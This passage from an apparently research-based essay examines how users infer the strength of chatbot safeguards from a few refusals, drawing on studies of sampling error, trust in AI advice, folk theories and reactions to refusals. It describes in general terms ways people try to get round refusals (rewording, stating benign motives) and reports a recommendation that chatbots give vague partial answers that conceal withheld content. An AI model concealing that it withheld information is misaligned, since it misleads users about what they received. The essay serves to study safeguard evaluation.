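A product can also change between attempts without announcement. Dai and colleagues built a monitoring system, AI Watchman, that repeated their Wikipedia requests about every two weeks. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. The newer GPT-5 showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing two articles on abortion that it had repeated before. OpenAI had announced neither change.

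These percentages come from small samples, with about ten articles per topic and one request per article in each round, so a few borderline articles could have produced part of the jump by chance. To check for this, the researchers made their 100 extra requests for some of the articles and concluded that abortion-related refusals probably had increased. They don't report a similar check for the articles about Israel.

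An update also limits which attempts a user can add together. Fifty refusals in spring and fifty in autumn give a ceiling of 3% only if the safeguard stayed the same. If the company replaced it in July, only the autumn attempts apply to the current product, and the ceiling is about 6%.

### Faults that testing has not found

The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970) that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". One failure disproves the claim that a program always works, but a thousand correct results don't prove it, because the program might fail on the next input.

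In *On the reliability of programs*, Dijkstra describes a machine at his university that multiplied pairs of 27-bit numbers. There were 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and the machine could do about 2¹⁴ a second, so trying them all would have taken some 30,000 years. He argued that testing a random sample wouldn't solve the problem, because it could miss whole classes of critical cases.

Chatbots are harder to test in both respects. There are far more possible messages than multiplications, and a chatbot may respond differently to a request that someone has already tested, whereas a working multiplier gives the same answer every time.

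Dijkstra's remedy was to study a program's structure and reason about why it must work. Ordinary users can't do this with a commercial chatbot. Dijkstra also wanted programs with no faults at all, whereas a safeguard may be useful even if it sometimes fails. A well-designed sample of attempts can estimate how often a safeguard fails on a particular kind of request, but it can't show that no reliable attack exists.

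Attackers make the problem worse because they look for the cases that a random sample would miss. In his computer security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (1998) considered it a fallacy for companies to advertise a product as secure because nobody had won the prize they offered for breaking it.

Schneier argued that contests offering a prize for breaking a security system often set artificial rules and hide information that a serious attacker would obtain. Nobody controls or measures the effort either. Ten people may each spend 100 hours trying the same things, and they may not be competent. The prize also tends to be too small to attract experts. At $125 an hour, which Schneier called a conservative rate, $10,000 would pay for about two weeks of work, with no guarantee of winning. He gave the example of FEAL, an encryption method whose designers ran a contest in the mid-1980s. Nobody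 won, but cryptographers later broke the method repeatedly.

Schneier imagined offering $10,000 to the first person to break into his house and steal a book. If nobody managed it, the house might still be easy to rob. Perhaps no capable burglar had heard of the offer, or one had got in and decided to come back when there was something more valuable to take.

The objection about effort applies especially to casual probing. If 1,000 people type much the same question about explosives and all get refusals, the rule of three gives a ceiling of 0.3% on the success rate for that question, asked in that way. The ceiling doesn't apply to what a skilled person could achieve in a week. Schneier's argument applies only to failed attempts, however. A successful break is real even if the contest was badly designed, though it may be minor.

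He made exceptions for a few contests, including the RSA challenges, which invited people to factor large numbers of the kind used in encryption. The rules were fair, and capable researchers were already working on the problem for their own reasons. In general, he thought the best measure of a system's trustworthiness was how much analysis it had received, and people had analyzed the most trusted methods for years.

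## What do people conclude from the answers they get?

After a chatbot refuses a request, most people form an impression of the product rather than calculate an upper bound. They apply that impression to requests they have never sent, as the two colleagues did after asking about explosives and a neighbour's wireless network. Researchers don't seem to have measured how people generalise in this way about safeguards, so predictions have to be drawn from studies of how people judge whether an AI's answers are correct and how they choose between gambles after trying them out.

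### From one answer to the next question

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the step the human generalization function. Suppose a person thinks a model, f, has a 60% chance of answering question x correctly. The researchers write this belief as b(x | f). The person then sees the model's reply to a different question, x′, and raises the estimate to 70%. The new belief is b(x | x′, f), and the human generalization function is whatever rule leads from the reply to that belief. The change is:

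Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

In this case, the person's belief changes by 10 percentage points. It doesn't change if the person thinks the request that was tested has no bearing on the forbidden one. The man who asked about explosives saw the reply to one request and changed his belief about every forbidden request.

To measure the function, Vafa and his co-authors recruited people through Prolific and took questions from two standard collections for testing language models. The questions covered 79 tasks, from law and literature to logic puzzles. Each respondent estimated how likely a language model was to get one question right, saw how a model had answered another question, and then gave a new estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions, and the researchers collected 18,972 judgements in total. They didn't name any model, which limited the influence of opinions about particular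 products.

In a pilot survey that paired questions at random, nobody changed their belief for most pairs. This suggests people can be more careful than the two colleagues were. But the survey asked about one specific question at a time, which may encourage care, and its questions were obviously diverse. Users may see all forbidden requests as the same kind of thing, and so generalise more freely from one to another.

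Because random pairs produced so few changes, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those in later rounds. The changes also followed a pattern. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a simple rule based only on whether the model had answered x′ correctly.

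Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more often than right ones. BERT predicted a change in 46% of cases after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Both figures are probably too high for everyday use, because BERT was trained on pairs chosen to change minds, but the survey responses showed the same contrast. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour did little to raise people's confidence that the model could handle complex chemistry, while a wrong answer was more likely to affect it.

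People can get worse results from a better model if they generalise too far from its answers. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. The second model is at least as good on every question, but a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all mathematics and end up with more wrong answers than they would with the first.

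The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. They scored how well these predicted beliefs matched what each model could do, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a user who would rely on a model whenever it seemed more than 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.57. For a user who required 99% confidence because mistakes had serious consequences, it scored worst, at 0.379, narrowly behind the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date. The reversal happened because a capable model's successes raise people's expectations for other questions, including some that it gets wrong, and this may still be true of newer models.

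### Impressions that carry over

How well people think a chatbot did on one task can affect how well they expect it to do on the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested this with 240 American adults and a simulated assistant. The assistant did ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about pictures, in varying order. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures. After each round, participants saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

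Participants who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 higher in a simpler one. The researchers treat any such carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict, since participants were dealing with a single assistant and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. However, participants carried over their impression of the assistant. Once the analysis accounted for that impression, the assistant's actual accuracy on the earlier task made no further difference.

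Users can also reasonably judge the safeguards on one subject partly by those on another, because the same company trains the model and sets the filters. This becomes a mistake when the company protects some subjects much more heavily than others, as Anthropic does with compiled programs and source code.

Within each task, people changed their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change with the one Bayes' theorem would require, given how firmly the person held their starting belief. Suppose someone begins at 60% and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen four answers. A wrong answer should lower it to (0.6 × 4) / 5, or 48%. Participants typically moved about half as far as they should have, which would leave this person at 54%.

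### Learning with and without feedback

The participants in that study saw the correct answer after every round, and they learned slowly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people don't see the correct answers.

In the researchers' first three experiments, students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant, in most cases OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, so the researchers could see how much its record mattered.

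| Fifth conversation | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure students, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure students, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident students, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident students, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Students in the feedback group were told after each conversation whether their final answer was correct. Those who got no feedback were as easily persuaded by an assistant that had been wrong four times as by one that had been right four times, since the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. The confident students had answered the fifth question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Nearly half of those who had received only bad advice and no feedback still gave in.

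The comparison between confident students is the stronger evidence because the researchers assigned feedback at random within a single experiment, whereas they ran the two experiments with unsure students at different times.

Students' trust in the assistant started high and fell only when feedback exposed mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary at first and to trust the assistant more as it proved itself. Knowledge gave people some protection against being misled. Across all four experiments, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than when it argued for a falsehood among people who were 90% sure of their own answer, but only about one point more persuasive among people who were 50% sure.

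With enough feedback, people can learn quite subtle things about an AI. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The colours were equally common, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. In three of the four groups, the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was higher, although in two of these groups it was systematically overconfident or underconfident. Participants' accuracy in these three groups rose from 55–62% in the first ten rounds to 86–88% in the last ten of 50.

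The fourth group had to learn that higher confidence meant the AI was more likely to be wrong. Accuracy in this group rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of its members never really learned the pattern, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Li and Steyvers conclude that these people couldn't overcome their initial assumption. Similarly, someone who believes that a stricter chatbot is harder to misuse might need to see strict products fail repeatedly before giving up that belief.

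Experience without feedback may even make people's beliefs less accurate. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied how much time people think AI saves on small jobs such as finding a spelling mistake. People predicted that it would save an average of 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5. In a further study of 592 people, some had to do two tasks with a chatbot and others had to do them alone. Those who had used the chatbot then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone, and were less likely to agree that working alone was faster. People who chose the chatbot for those later tasks took about seven seconds longer.

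The timer was hidden, so participants never found out how long they had taken. Yu and colleagues didn't test a visible timer, so their results can't show that feedback would have corrected the error. The evidence that beliefs got worse is weaker than the evidence that they were wrong to begin with, because it comes from a seven-point agreement scale that people filled in right after the tasks.

People who test a safeguard casually can see whether the chatbot refused, but not whether it would have refused a similar request on another subject or whether the company's monitoring flagged the attempt. If the chatbot answers, they have no graders like those at DEF CON to tell them whether the safeguard failed.

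### Small samples and rare failures

A large random sample usually resembles the population it comes from. Tversky and Kahneman (1971), in *Belief in the law of small numbers*, argued that people wrongly expect the same of small samples. They asked psychologists at professional meetings to imagine that an experiment on 20 people had produced a statistically significant result, and to estimate the probability that another 10 people, analysed separately, would also produce one. The median answer was 85%. A reasonable estimate is about 48%, and only 9 of the 84 respondents gave a figure between 40% and 60%.

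These were trained researchers, so knowing statistics evidently doesn't remove the error. Tversky and Kahneman argue that experience doesn't remove it either, because people who get an unexpected result look for a cause and rarely put it down to chance. For example, a user whose request fails, then succeeds a minute later with "please" added, might credit the word rather than chance.

They also describe a psychologist who offers infants a choice of two toys and finds that four of the first five prefer the same one. Many psychologists would feel some confidence that the preference was real, but a result at least that lopsided would occur three times in eight if infants had no preference. Someone who makes five forbidden requests and gets four refusals has the same amount of data.

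People also underestimate how reliable large samples are. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, paid participants for accurate judgements about coin flips. Participants overestimated how likely short sequences were to be balanced between heads and tails, and underestimated how likely large samples were to come out close to half heads. If people reason about safeguards in the same way, they will give too much weight to their own three attempts and too little to a developer's test of 1,000 requests.

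This is hard to reconcile with the slow learning that Biswas and his co-authors observed. Tversky and Kahneman knew of earlier work in which people inferred too little from the evidence, a tendency called conservatism, and noted that their own respondents did the opposite. The findings may differ because people rely heavily on a small sample when they have no other information, but change their minds slowly once they have an opinion. These studies don't test that explanation directly.

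Small samples cause another problem when the important event is rare. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click showed one possible result. They could click as often as they liked before choosing a gamble to play for real money.

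In one choice, students could take a 2.5% chance of 32 points or a 25% chance of 3 points. Of those who had read the odds, 64% chose the chance of 32 points, compared with 12% of those who had clicked. In another choice, between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4 points, 36% of those who had read the odds took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had clicked. In both cases, the students who had learned by clicking chose as if the rare result (winning 32 points, or getting nothing) was less likely than it was.

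The students had looked at very few results, a median of 15 clicks for both buttons together, and 78% of them saw the rare result less often than its true odds would predict. This happens because small samples under-represent rare results more often than they over-represent them. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times, with a 10% chance of the rare result on every draw. On average they will see it twice, but 392 of them will see it once or never, while only 323 will see it three times or more.

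Researchers have disagreed about how much of this is psychological. Fox and Hadar attributed the effect to sampling error, arguing that people who haven't seen a rare event lack information about it rather than giving it too little weight. Barron and Ursino (2013) discuss this objection in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* and argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error. The dispute matters for people who have made hundreds of attempts and seen a few succeed, because they might still treat safeguard failures as rarer than they are. For someone who has tried once or twice, missing information is enough to cause the error.

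Later work has also found that people choose differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from experience. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, reports systematic discrepancies between the two kinds of choice. Its data, published as *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018), come from 28 publications.

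Hertwig and his co-authors suggest that doctors and parents can disagree over vaccination because doctors learn about the risks from experience and parents read about them. A parent reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a particular vaccine, while a doctor has given it for years and hardly ever seen one. Similarly, a person who reads that a chatbot's safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts may worry about it more than a regular user who has never seen it fail, although both have accurate information.

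### After a visible mistake

The evidence so far mostly concerns failures that people don't see. When they do see one, they may judge a machine more harshly than a person. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose whether their pay would depend on future predictions by a statistical algorithm or a human forecaster. Those who had watched the algorithm make predictions were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

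Later writers have often cited this work as evidence that people dislike algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Their own research found that people prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement. The two findings are compatible if people start by trusting machines but lose that trust quickly.

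The fourth experiment by Jones and his co-authors shows roughly that pattern. Adults discussed questions with either GPT-5 or another person, and learned the correct answer each time. An AI that had been right in all four earlier conversations persuaded 90% of people in the fifth, while one that had been right in half of them persuaded 55%. The figures for human advisers were 51% and 45%. A mixed record reduced the AI's persuasiveness far more, but the AI still did at least as well as the human advisers. The experiment isn't a clean test of aversion, because the human advisers may have argued too poorly to benefit much from a perfect record.

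Other recent evidence points to a milder reaction. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

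A participant who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate should have been willing to pay up to 45, 35 or 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have expected to do worse than the examples. But if that were the only reason for the low bids, the average should have fallen from 27 cents to about 15. It fell much less, so people seem to have underreacted to the errors.

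Anthis and colleagues also expected mistakes on easy diagrams to put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Two opposite predictions for safeguards

These studies suggest that a few refusals will make people too confident in a safeguard. Most people who test a safeguard that rarely fails will see only refusals, and those who believe in the law of small numbers will take them as typical of the product.

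They also suggest that one vivid failure will leave people with too little confidence in the safeguards. Mistakes change beliefs more than correct answers do, people may be less forgiving of machines than of other people, and a bad impression can spread from one subject to another. Two people using the same chatbot could therefore misjudge its safeguards in opposite ways because it happened to answer one of them and refuse the other.

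The slow learning that Biswas and his co-authors found would reverse both predictions. Consider again the user who thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be strong, failing in 1% of attempts, or weak, failing in 30%. If this user changes their mind only half as much as they should, the results are as follows:

| After one attempt | Correct confidence that the safeguard is strong | Confidence after half the correct change |
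|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 59% | about 55% |
| Success | 3% | about 27% |

Someone who learns slowly from each test has too little confidence in a safeguard after a refusal and too much after a successful attempt to get past it. But Biswas and his co-authors measured small changes over ten rounds, and a single alarming reply may affect people differently.

The table also shows that a sharp loss of confidence can be justified. This user is right to distrust the safeguard almost completely after a successful attempt. The same distrust would be a mistake for someone with good earlier evidence. A user who was 99% sure that the safeguard was strong should still be about 77% sure afterwards. Distrust can also go too far if the user mistakes a harmless answer for a dangerous one, or concludes from one bad answer about wireless networks that the chatbot would help with anything.

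These studies all measured beliefs about correctness, reliance on advice, time savings or choices between gambles, and none measured beliefs about safeguards. The difference could matter because a wrong answer is bad for the person who asked, whereas a person who gets past a safeguard may be delighted. Dietvorst and his co-authors studied people whose pay depended on accurate forecasts, but a novelist who finally gets a gory scene may decide that the safeguard is weak and like the product more. Losing trust in a product is probably separate from losing belief in its safeguards, and the work on algorithms mostly concerns trust.

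The gambling experiments were also much simpler than real chatbot use. *The future of decisions from experience* (Olschewski and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers have mostly studied a simplified task in which people repeatedly choose between two options and see numbers as results. The odds stay fixed, and the students in Haifa had a reason to keep clicking until they felt ready to choose. Chatbot users change their wording and subject between attempts and often have no decision to make. They also stop sooner, often after one attempt, so they are even less likely than the students to see a rare event.

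The prediction about refusals is therefore safer. It relies partly on arithmetic, since most people who make a few attempts will miss a rare failure whatever their psychology. The prediction about failures depends on what the person believed beforehand, whether they judged the answer correctly and how far they generalised from it.

None of these experiments includes anything like worst-case strength. A student who kept clicking would eventually have learned the true odds of both gambles, but a user who sent chatbot A only plain requests would never find its easy bypass.

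Researchers could test both predictions about the success rate per attempt by adapting Vafa and his co-authors' survey. They would ask people how likely a chatbot is to refuse one forbidden request, show them its reply to a different one, and then repeat the question. They would compare both estimates with the measured refusal rate.

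## What theories do people hold about why a chatbot refuses?

How far someone generalises from a refusal probably depends on what they think caused it. The man who asked about explosives might expect milder wording to get an answer if he thinks the word itself triggered the refusal, but expect another refusal if he thinks the company has banned the whole subject. Both beliefs are folk theories. Researchers have studied folk theories of social media and home computing for longer than those of chatbots, and nobody seems to have asked people directly how they think a chatbot's safeguards work. The closest evidence comes from that older research and from studies of how people react to refusals.

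### Theories about social media feeds

Facebook uses an algorithm to choose which of their friends' posts users see. To find out how many users knew this, Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, whose mix of sex, age, ethnicity and social class roughly matched that of the US population. They asked each participant whether a public post by a hypothetical friend would appear in their feed, and why they might have missed posts in the past.

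Twenty-five of the 40 participants didn't know that Facebook filtered their feed. They thought they missed posts because they scrolled too fast or didn't visit often enough. The researchers then showed participants everything their friends had recently posted, next to the part that Facebook had displayed. Participants had often assumed that a friend was choosing to leave them out, as in the remark quoted in the paper's title.

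Of the 15 who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that they saw far more from some friends than from others. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news.

*First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), a later paper with Eslami as lead author, reports ten folk theories from interviews with 40 Facebook users. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* lists them. Some participants thought they saw more from people they interacted with, and some thought adding a photo reduced a post's reach. Others believed Facebook picked posts at random, or that it was an all-seeing power nobody could understand.

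When asked how they would change what appeared in their feeds, participants used only two of the ten theories: interacting more with the person, or using Facebook's own controls. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of any way to do it. People can evidently describe a theory in an interview without relying on it when they have to act, and some have no workable theory.

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues studied where such theories come from in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018). They interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 from a US university community and wrote on cards everything each person thought might affect who saw their posts. Participants arranged the cards to show how they thought the platform worked. The researchers then gave them more cards with factors from earlier studies and asked them to adjust the arrangement.

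Most participants (89%) drew on what they saw on the platform. Half combined this with outside information, such as articles or advice from friends. Everyone who relied only on their own observations had above-average internet skills, while everyone who relied only on outside sources had below-average skills, though the second group had just three people, judging by the percentages.

Seventeen of the 28 held their theories loosely, and one of them tripled the number of factors in their theory after seeing the extra cards. Eight held theories that the researchers classed as rigid, and ignored the new cards or gave them little importance. Rigid theories tended to come from a person's own observations and inferences, with little input from anyone else. If the same is true of chatbots, a person who has tested a safeguard may be harder to correct than one who has only read about it. The evidence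 for this is weak, however, because it comes from eight people's views of social media.

Interviews can uncover theories but can't show how common they are. In *What's the Folk Theory*, French and Hancock (2017) used a method that works with much larger samples. They collected the metaphors that 3,375 people used for Facebook's feed and Twitter, had a second sample of 1,547 people group the metaphors to identify underlying theories, and repeated the grouping with 1,597 more. A similar survey could show what share of chatbot users think refusals come from a list of banned words.

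### Theories about viruses and hackers

Home computer security is a closer parallel to chatbot safeguards because both involve defending against attackers. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security*, Wash (2010) interviewed home computer users and identified eight folk models, four of viruses and four of hackers. People used these models to justify ignoring expert advice. Some thought hackers targeted only rich or important people, so they saw little reason to protect their own machines. Others thought a virus was a badly made program that did nothing unless someone downloaded and ran it, so they relied on avoiding suspicious downloads and saw less need for antivirus software.

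Wash argued that botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals use to attack others, take advantage of gaps in these models. A person who expects hackers to look for rich victims has no reason to suspect that a criminal is using their old laptop to attack somebody else.

A technically wrong theory can still lead to sensible behaviour. In *Influencing Mental Models of Security*, Wash and Rader (2011) proposed that researchers try to shape ordinary users' models without requiring them to think like experts. Quartz describes Willett Kempton's 1986 study of home heating, in which some people thought a thermostat worked like a tap, with more heat flowing the further they turned it. This is wrong, but in some cases it led them to use less energy than people with the more accurate theory.

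Having no firm theory may be worse than having one. In *Too Much Knowledge* (2015), Wash and Rader surveyed US internet users and found that those with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to say they protected themselves.

A theory about why a chatbot refuses may help a user get what they want, but that is weak evidence that it describes the safeguard accurately. A novelist who believes that a chatbot objects to the word "stab" might write "wound" instead and get the scene. Because the theory worked, the novelist has no reason to revise it, but can learn almost nothing from it about whether the chatbot would help someone plan a real attack.

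### Theories about chatbots

Research on people's theories about chatbots has mostly covered topics other than refusals. For *Into the black box*, Li, Kim and Lou (2026) held focus groups with laypeople about ChatGPT and similar tools. Participants had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what the chatbot is like, and what users expect of it. Safety rules aren't one of these three areas, though they could come up under any of them. Participants built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", trying chatbots out, and comparing them with familiar objects. These theories influenced how they used the chatbots.

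Users could easily form a theory of refusals by the same methods. A user who knows the term "content filter" might compare it with a school's web filter, which blocks certain sites for everyone, and then try a few requests to see what gets through.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied privacy in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*. They asked 21 people to book a hotel through Google's Gemini, which used Google's own hotel search, and through ChatGPT, which used a service from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew where they thought their data went. The researchers found four mental models, each giving the chatbot a different role. In one, the chatbot represented the company that made it. Participants trusted ChatGPT's arrangement with an outside company more, and their models of it were simpler and more consistent.

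The researchers asked about data, privacy concerns and the controls people wanted, so we can't tell from these models how participants would have explained a refusal. But the models do suggest that a simple picture of a system can make people trust it more, even when more companies are involved.

*Discursively negotiating AI* used text mining to study how online communities describe chatbots. Two of its four categories were the chatbot as a "creative partner" and as a "technology of power". Someone who sees a chatbot as a partner might take a refusal personally, and someone who sees it as a technology of power might interpret the refusal as censorship, but this is a guess.

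### How people react to refusals

The largest of these studies on refusals is *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 480 Americans through Prolific and had each judge eight replies, for a total of 3,840 question-reply pairs. The questions concerned dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy, but looked harmless. Each came with a motive for the participant to adopt. For example, a request for classic jokes came either from a humorist compiling a book or from someone looking for jokes to use against particular groups.

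The researchers had prepared five kinds of reply to each question: a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, a refusal that offered related information (redirection), and a partial answer. The partial answers were deliberately vague. They discussed the subject in general terms, left out anything a person could act on, and never mentioned that anything was missing. Participants rated the replies on seven-point scales. The table gives the average number of points by which each kind of reply fell below a full answer:

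| Kind of reply | Complied with the request | Satisfaction | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Refusal with a reason | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Redirection | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Partial answer | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Partial answers lowered satisfaction less than half as much as flat refusals did. The motive made almost no difference to most ratings, which depended far more on whether participants felt the reply had given them as much as they expected.

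Zheng and colleagues also report that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, but this looks mistaken. Their analysis treated the motive, the kind of reply and whether the reply suited the motive as separate influences, although the first two determine the third. Adding the published coefficients for each combination gives an average satisfaction with flat refusals about 0.7 points higher for malicious motives than for harmless ones, so participants may have minded a refusal less when they thought they deserved it.

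All of these participants were playing a role and reading replies written in advance. People who need an answer may react more strongly, as some did in *Beyond the Single Turn*, the study of chatbots and mental health support. After their survey, the researchers interviewed six users and ten mental health professionals. One user had come to think of ChatGPT as a friend, partly because of newspaper articles, and was angry when it wouldn't discuss something. Another felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online argument, despite knowing that the refusal came from a machine with safety protocols. Having an accurate theory didn't stop this participant from also holding an inaccurate one and feeling hurt.

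A third user mentioned that alcohol was more tiring with age, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. The user began to worry about privacy and what "they" would do with the information. A fourth, who used ChatGPT for spiritual guidance, described the "safety model" popping up to say it couldn't break curses. This user thought refusals came from something separate from the main system, which is sometimes true, and that the system judged religious practice by Western standards.

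A sample of six self-selected people can show that such interpretations exist, but not how common they are. The six had also turned to a chatbot for comfort, so they were more likely to feel betrayed by a refusal than someone testing whether it will explain how to pick a lock.

### Refusals that people don't notice

The users in these interviews distinguished hard refusals, in which the chatbot openly declines, from soft ones, in which it steers the conversation elsewhere. One user, who called soft refusals "camouflaged", had learned to spot them from stock phrases in paragraphs that otherwise seemed to continue the conversation. She thought newer users would find soft refusals gentler, but she preferred hard ones because she then at least knew that something she had said was "tripping the system".

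People may miss a soft refusal because a vague reply has many other possible explanations, such as the chatbot not knowing the answer or the question being unclear. Facebook users had similar explanations for missing posts, and most of those who discovered that Facebook was filtering posts did so by comparing what they saw from different friends. A chatbot user usually sees one reply and has no full answer to compare it with.

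The ratings in the table fit this account. Zheng and colleagues classed partial answers as refusals, but participants rated them much closer to compliance than any other kind of refusal. Participants also rated them about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, although the researchers had written them to hide that anything was missing. The researchers didn't ask participants whether they had noticed a safeguard, so some may have recognised one and preferred the vaguer reply.

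A person who mistakes a partial answer for a full one will think the safeguard failed. If they instead assume the chatbot is vague because it doesn't know the answer, they won't think about safeguards at all. Either mistake would make the product look less protected than it is. Surveys such as Grosse and Ebert's, in which most regular users said a chatbot had never refused them anything, would also miss refusals that users didn't notice.

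It is unclear how often chatbots refuse by giving a partial answer. When Zheng and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partial answers were less common than other kinds of refusal, but those models are now old. The researchers recommend partial answers to keep users happy while withholding dangerous details. If companies follow that advice, ordinary users will find safeguards harder to see.

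Friendlier wording can have a similar effect. The user who disliked camouflaged refusals praised Replika, a companion chatbot, for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This wording avoids blaming the user, but it presents a restriction as a lack of ability. Someone who believed it might expect the next version to answer.

### Four possible theories of safeguards

These studies suggest at least four theories that people might use to interpret a casual test. No study documents any of them in full, and the conclusions in the table are all inferences about what someone who held each theory would think.

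| Theory | Conclusion after a refusal | Conclusion after an answer | Evidence that people hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of banned words | My message contained a banned word | My wording avoided the list | One ambiguous remark |
| A persona that can be talked round | I haven't convinced it yet | I won it over | Users describe chatbots as friends; the rest is inferred |
| A human moderator | Somebody saw my message | Nobody was watching | Inferred from one user's fear of surveillance |
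| A company policy switch | The company has banned this subject | The company allows it | Users describe refusals as corporate; the switch is inferred |

#### A list of banned words

The user who spoke of "tripping the system" may have been thinking of particular words, but the phrase fits a filter that responds to meaning equally well. The theory that particular words trigger refusals is easy to arrive at because older spam and swearing filters worked largely by matching words.

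Someone who thinks a chatbot refuses requests because of a list of banned words will probably test the theory by rewording a refused request. If the chatbot answers the new version, the theory seems confirmed, although the rewording may have changed the request's meaning, or the chatbot may have answered by chance. If it refuses again, the person can assume that another word was on the list.

Sending the same request again unchanged is a better test, because a fixed word list should always produce the same result. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 repeated a Wikipedia article on some attempts and refused on others, which a word list alone can't explain. The theory may still be partly right, since Larsen's results hint that blunt words go with steadier replies.

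#### A persona that can be talked round

There is good evidence that some people treat a chatbot as someone who could choose to help them. The user who thought of ChatGPT as a friend believed it owed him a conversation, and the user who had asked about alcohol wanted a chatbot clever enough to tell that he was sincere. Neither said that a user could argue a chatbot out of a refusal. That idea is an inference from how people behave with friends.

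Someone who thinks a chatbot can be talked out of refusing would explain themselves, appeal to its sympathy or keep arguing. If the chatbot then answered, they would think they had persuaded it. If it still refused, they could keep their theory by assuming they hadn't been persuasive enough.

This theory is also partly true. Zheng and colleagues asked nine models the same questions with no stated motive, a harmless one and a malicious one. When a question looked innocent, the models often answered if the motive was harmless and refused more if it was malicious. The motive also affected replies to harmful-looking questions, but the models refused more of those overall. What users say about themselves can therefore change the reply. But someone who believes the theory and gets an answer this way might conclude that the safeguards depend entirely on the chatbot's goodwill, and overlook any separate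 filters or account monitoring.

#### A human moderator

The user who worried about what "they" would do with his remarks about alcohol clearly felt watched, but he didn't say that a person had read the message and decided to refuse. Some of the Facebook users also thought the company saw everything. Nobody appears to have recorded chatbot users attributing a particular refusal to a person.

Anyone who did believe this would probably find an answer reassuring, particularly if no warning or account suspension followed. But a company may still look for misuse weeks later, so someone who hears nothing for a few days has learned very little about its monitoring.

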